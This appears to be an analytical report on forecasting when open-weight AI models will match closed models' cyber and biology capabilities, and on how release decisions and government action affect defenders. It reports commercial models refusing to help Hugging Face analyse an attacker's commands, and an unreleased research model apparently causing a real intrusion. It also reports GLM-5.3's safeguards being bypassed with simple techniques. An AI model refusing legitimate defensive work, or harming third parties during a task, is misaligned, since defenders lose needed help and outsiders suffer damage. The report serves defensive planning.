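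AISI can't measure the factor directly for the newest models. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without AISI's token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

A general index's lag can give the wrong date when used to forecast a single domain. CAISI found GLM-5.2 two months further behind overall than in cyber, so using the general lag would have made a cyber forecast two months too late. Epoch AI instead estimates a longer lag in cyber than overall. Its general lag of 4 months implies that open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview in early August, while its cyber lag of 6 to 7 months implies October or early November.

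Average lags also leave out the levels that no open-weight model has reached. These may have the longest lags, and they include the capabilities people worry about most. For example, neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest range, so past results don't include a lag for it.

Jumps in capability make the forecast less certain, though they don't always lengthen the lag. Open-weight models matched o1-preview on several benchmarks in 4.3 months and nearly matched Mythos Preview's exploit results in under five months, but on WeirdML they had not matched the o1 jump after 11 months. The lag depends largely on whether other developers know how the leader made the jump and have suitable tasks to train their models on.

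A forecaster who counts from a model's announcement may start too early, because the model may not yet have had the capability in question. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that performed better and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI notes that capability can jump without a new model release.

Forecasts based on public benchmarks tend to be too early. The WeirdML team found that the open-weight lag was about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, and a real target is more like a private test, since no developer could have trained on it. The choice of benchmark matters less when an evaluator such as AISI has built its own tasks.

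Weak elicitation can make a forecast too late, because open-weight models may already have abilities that the tests missed. Further training after a release can also make a capability arrive sooner than forecast. For example, a well-equipped outside group could have taken GLM-5.2's weights and attempted the post-training that produced GLM-5.3. If it had succeeded, the capability would have arrived without any announcement.

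### Decisions by closed developers

A closed developer chooses when the public learns of a capability. Suppose a company has a model for seven months before announcing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open-weight model matches it five months after the announcement. The open-weight model is a year behind, but defenders outside the company have had only five months' warning. If the company never announces its model, those defenders may have no warning.

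Unreleased AI models can already have serious cyber abilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's investigation found that the main cause was IM1, an unreleased research model that it was running in cyber tests with reduced safeguards. No public benchmark would have given a starting date for a forecast of when open-weight models would match IM1.

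Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities but gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders had 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Limiting access also kept other developers from using Mythos Preview's outputs for distillation, though this did not delay Z.ai for long.

### Decisions by open-weight developers

Open-weight developers can delay a release, weaken the model first or keep the weights private. Recent delays have been short. Commey's examples include OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, whose largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, and Kimi K3, whose weights followed after 11 days. The delay was 12 days for K3.1 Pro and 14 for GLM-5.3. The three recent delays are much shorter than the three-month forecast window.

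Z.ai said it delayed for safety reasons. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying a delay this way. Z.ai added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

The first two measures work only where someone chooses to run them. The third did not hold up well. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai itself acknowledged, according to Axios, that it can't control how people change or use the model once the weights are public.

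Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to weaken the model by cutting hacking data. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that it refused none of the tasks. Without a test of a version that kept the hacking data, it is impossible to tell how much the change weakened it. Attacking a network also draws on general skill at long tasks, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving.

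If one developer stops publishing weights altogether, the capability's arrival is delayed only until another developer releases a model that has it. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private, anyone with the hardware would still have had access to strong cyber abilities 68 days later through K3.1 Pro, although its weakened exploit skills may make it a poorer substitute. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. A lasting delay would require most of the leading ones to withhold their weights at the same time.

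### Government action

No government has a settled procedure for this decision. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not cover open-weight models so far. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that American and British government bodies recognise that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear way to act on this. Developers have no common standard either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release. They propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

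American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in China and don't let the state recall copies of weights held abroad. A forecast should therefore allow for government action to lengthen the lag of later models more than that of models already in training.

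### Who is delayed by withholding a model

Commey separates three quantities that the simple forecast treats as one. The first is the release-date lag. The second is substitution time, which is how long a particular actor needs to get an adequate model by any route, including theft, distillation, a foreign release or access through an intermediary. The third is the time until someone carries out an attack or puts a protection in place.

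The three can differ widely. A state agency may steal or build a substitute before any open-weight release. A small criminal group may have to wait until after the release, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3. Zhang proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, which would let a forecaster give different dates for different attackers.

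In Commey's model, skilled adversaries and ordinary defenders each obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a random time. The chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the average number of times a year the opportunity arises. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Publishing the weights at that point would help defenders slightly more than skilled adversaries, because a larger share of defenders would still lack a substitute. It would help unskilled attackers most, because they have almost no other way to get one.

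Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Release may still be the worse choice, because a released model can't be recalled and many new attackers may do more damage than better-equipped defenders prevent. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some. Controlled access was best in 8% of the combinations when the assumptions stayed within narrow ranges and in 32% when the ranges were wide. These shares show how much the answer depends on inputs that no one has measured, such as how quickly defenders deploy protection, and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

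The model is more useful for thinking about a head start like Project Glasswing. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and a public release ends the head start after τ years. The chance that a given defender finishes before both the adversary and the release is

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey had in mind a developer that later publishes its own model, but a rival's open-weight release ends the head start in the same way. The table uses Commey's rate for adversaries and the shortest and longest lags in AISI's range.

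| Average time to deploy protection | Release after 4 months | Release after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 93% |
| 3 months | 65% | 76% |
| 12 months | 25% | 35% |

A defender who needs a year to deploy would raise their chance of success by only 10 percentage points with three more months of delay, but by 40 points by cutting deployment to three months. These figures depend on how often adversaries are assumed to find a substitute. If they find one four times a year on average and the defender takes two years to deploy, the defender succeeds only one time in nine, even with an unlimited head start.

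### Capability and harm

The months after GLM-5.3's release provide the first real evidence on how capability turns into harm. Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the model had crossed the Mythos Preview threshold and that little had visibly changed a month after the weights came out. On 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it.

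Lambert's main point is that writing an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. GLM-5.3 helped Epoch AI's researchers write an exploit that could copy files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get the victim to visit a particular website. Even if a model makes one step easy, the slowest remaining step limits how quickly an attack can proceed.

A quiet month is weak evidence of safety, however, because attackers need time to plan and victims often report late. The October disclosures are also weak evidence of harm from open-weight models, because defenders and closed models find flaws too, and disclosing and fixing a flaw is partly good news. Judging the effect would require records of which models attackers used, and nobody has published a systematic set.

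### A range for each domain

A better forecast starts with lags measured in the same domain, then adjusts them for the causes of the delay. Nine estimates of the cyber lag from 2026 range from 4 months to more than 7, with a median of 5. Three of them concern the same model, GLM-5.2, so the true spread is probably wider. The ranges below are judgements based on these estimates and on the evidence from biology. They are counted from the day a closed developer makes the capability public.

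| Capability | Main cause of delay | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits for known flaws | whether a developer builds practice environments for it | 4–7 months |
| Attacking a defended network from start to finish | reliability over many steps | 4–10 months |
| Answering practical questions in biology | little, since the text is mostly public | 0–6 months |
| Helping a novice succeed in the laboratory | slow, costly and private experiments | unknown, probably longer |

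The second row gives a testable forecast. Kovacs reported on 2 December 2026 that OpenAI's models had beaten the hardest of AISI's ranges. An open-weight model should do the same between April and October 2027, or somewhat earlier if the lag is counted from the release of the first model that succeeded. The October date uses the 10-month lags that AISI measured in 2025, to allow for an unusually hard threshold.

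The evidence for the biology rows is weaker. A forecast date is of little use for practical questions, because open-weight models already answer them better than typical specialists. There is no lag estimate for laboratory help, and a cyber lag would be a poor substitute.

Partial progress is one of several indicators that would move these ranges. A rising share of early milestones suggests that complete successes are close. K3 reached about a third of ExploitBench's milestones without building any full exploits, and GLM-5.3, announced four weeks later, built some. The models come from different developers, so this sequence is only suggestive evidence.

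Developers' descriptions of their training also help with forecasting. If other companies plan to build cyber practice environments like Z.ai's, that would suggest the capability will arrive toward the early end of the forecast range. In biology, the equivalent signs would be a developer buying large numbers of unpublished laboratory results, or a trial in which novices using an open-weight model do better than novices without one.

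How much any one developer's decision can change the date when open-weight models reach a dangerous capability depends on how many developers are close to the lead. Hardware and price affect who can use the resulting model. If closed developers waited longer between finishing a model and announcing it, outsiders would get less warning, even if open-weight developers made no faster progress.

### Using the interval

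Defence planners should use the early end of the range, because preparing a few months too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. For exploits, that means expecting open-weight models to reach a capability about four months after a closed developer announces it.

Much of the work is ordinary security. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic protections and use AI in defence. In AISI's tests against a simulated company with basic protections, K3.1 Pro failed in seven of ten runs and succeeded in three.

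Delivering fixes sooner after they are written is especially valuable, since GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits. Finding flaws faster helps only if maintainers can keep up. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check AI-assisted vulnerability reports, rank them and pass them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly fixes follow. Commey suggests tying a head start to results such as tested patches and protected systems, so that it ends when the work is done rather than on a fixed date.

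Evaluators can test a model in the shorter interval between the developer's announcement and the release of the weights. AISI and CAISI published their findings on K3 four days before its weights came out, though they had run only a few tests.

Defenders also need a model that will help them in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attacker's commands, apparently because their safeguards classified the material as an attack. The company then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events without sending them to an outside provider. It now recommends that security teams choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.
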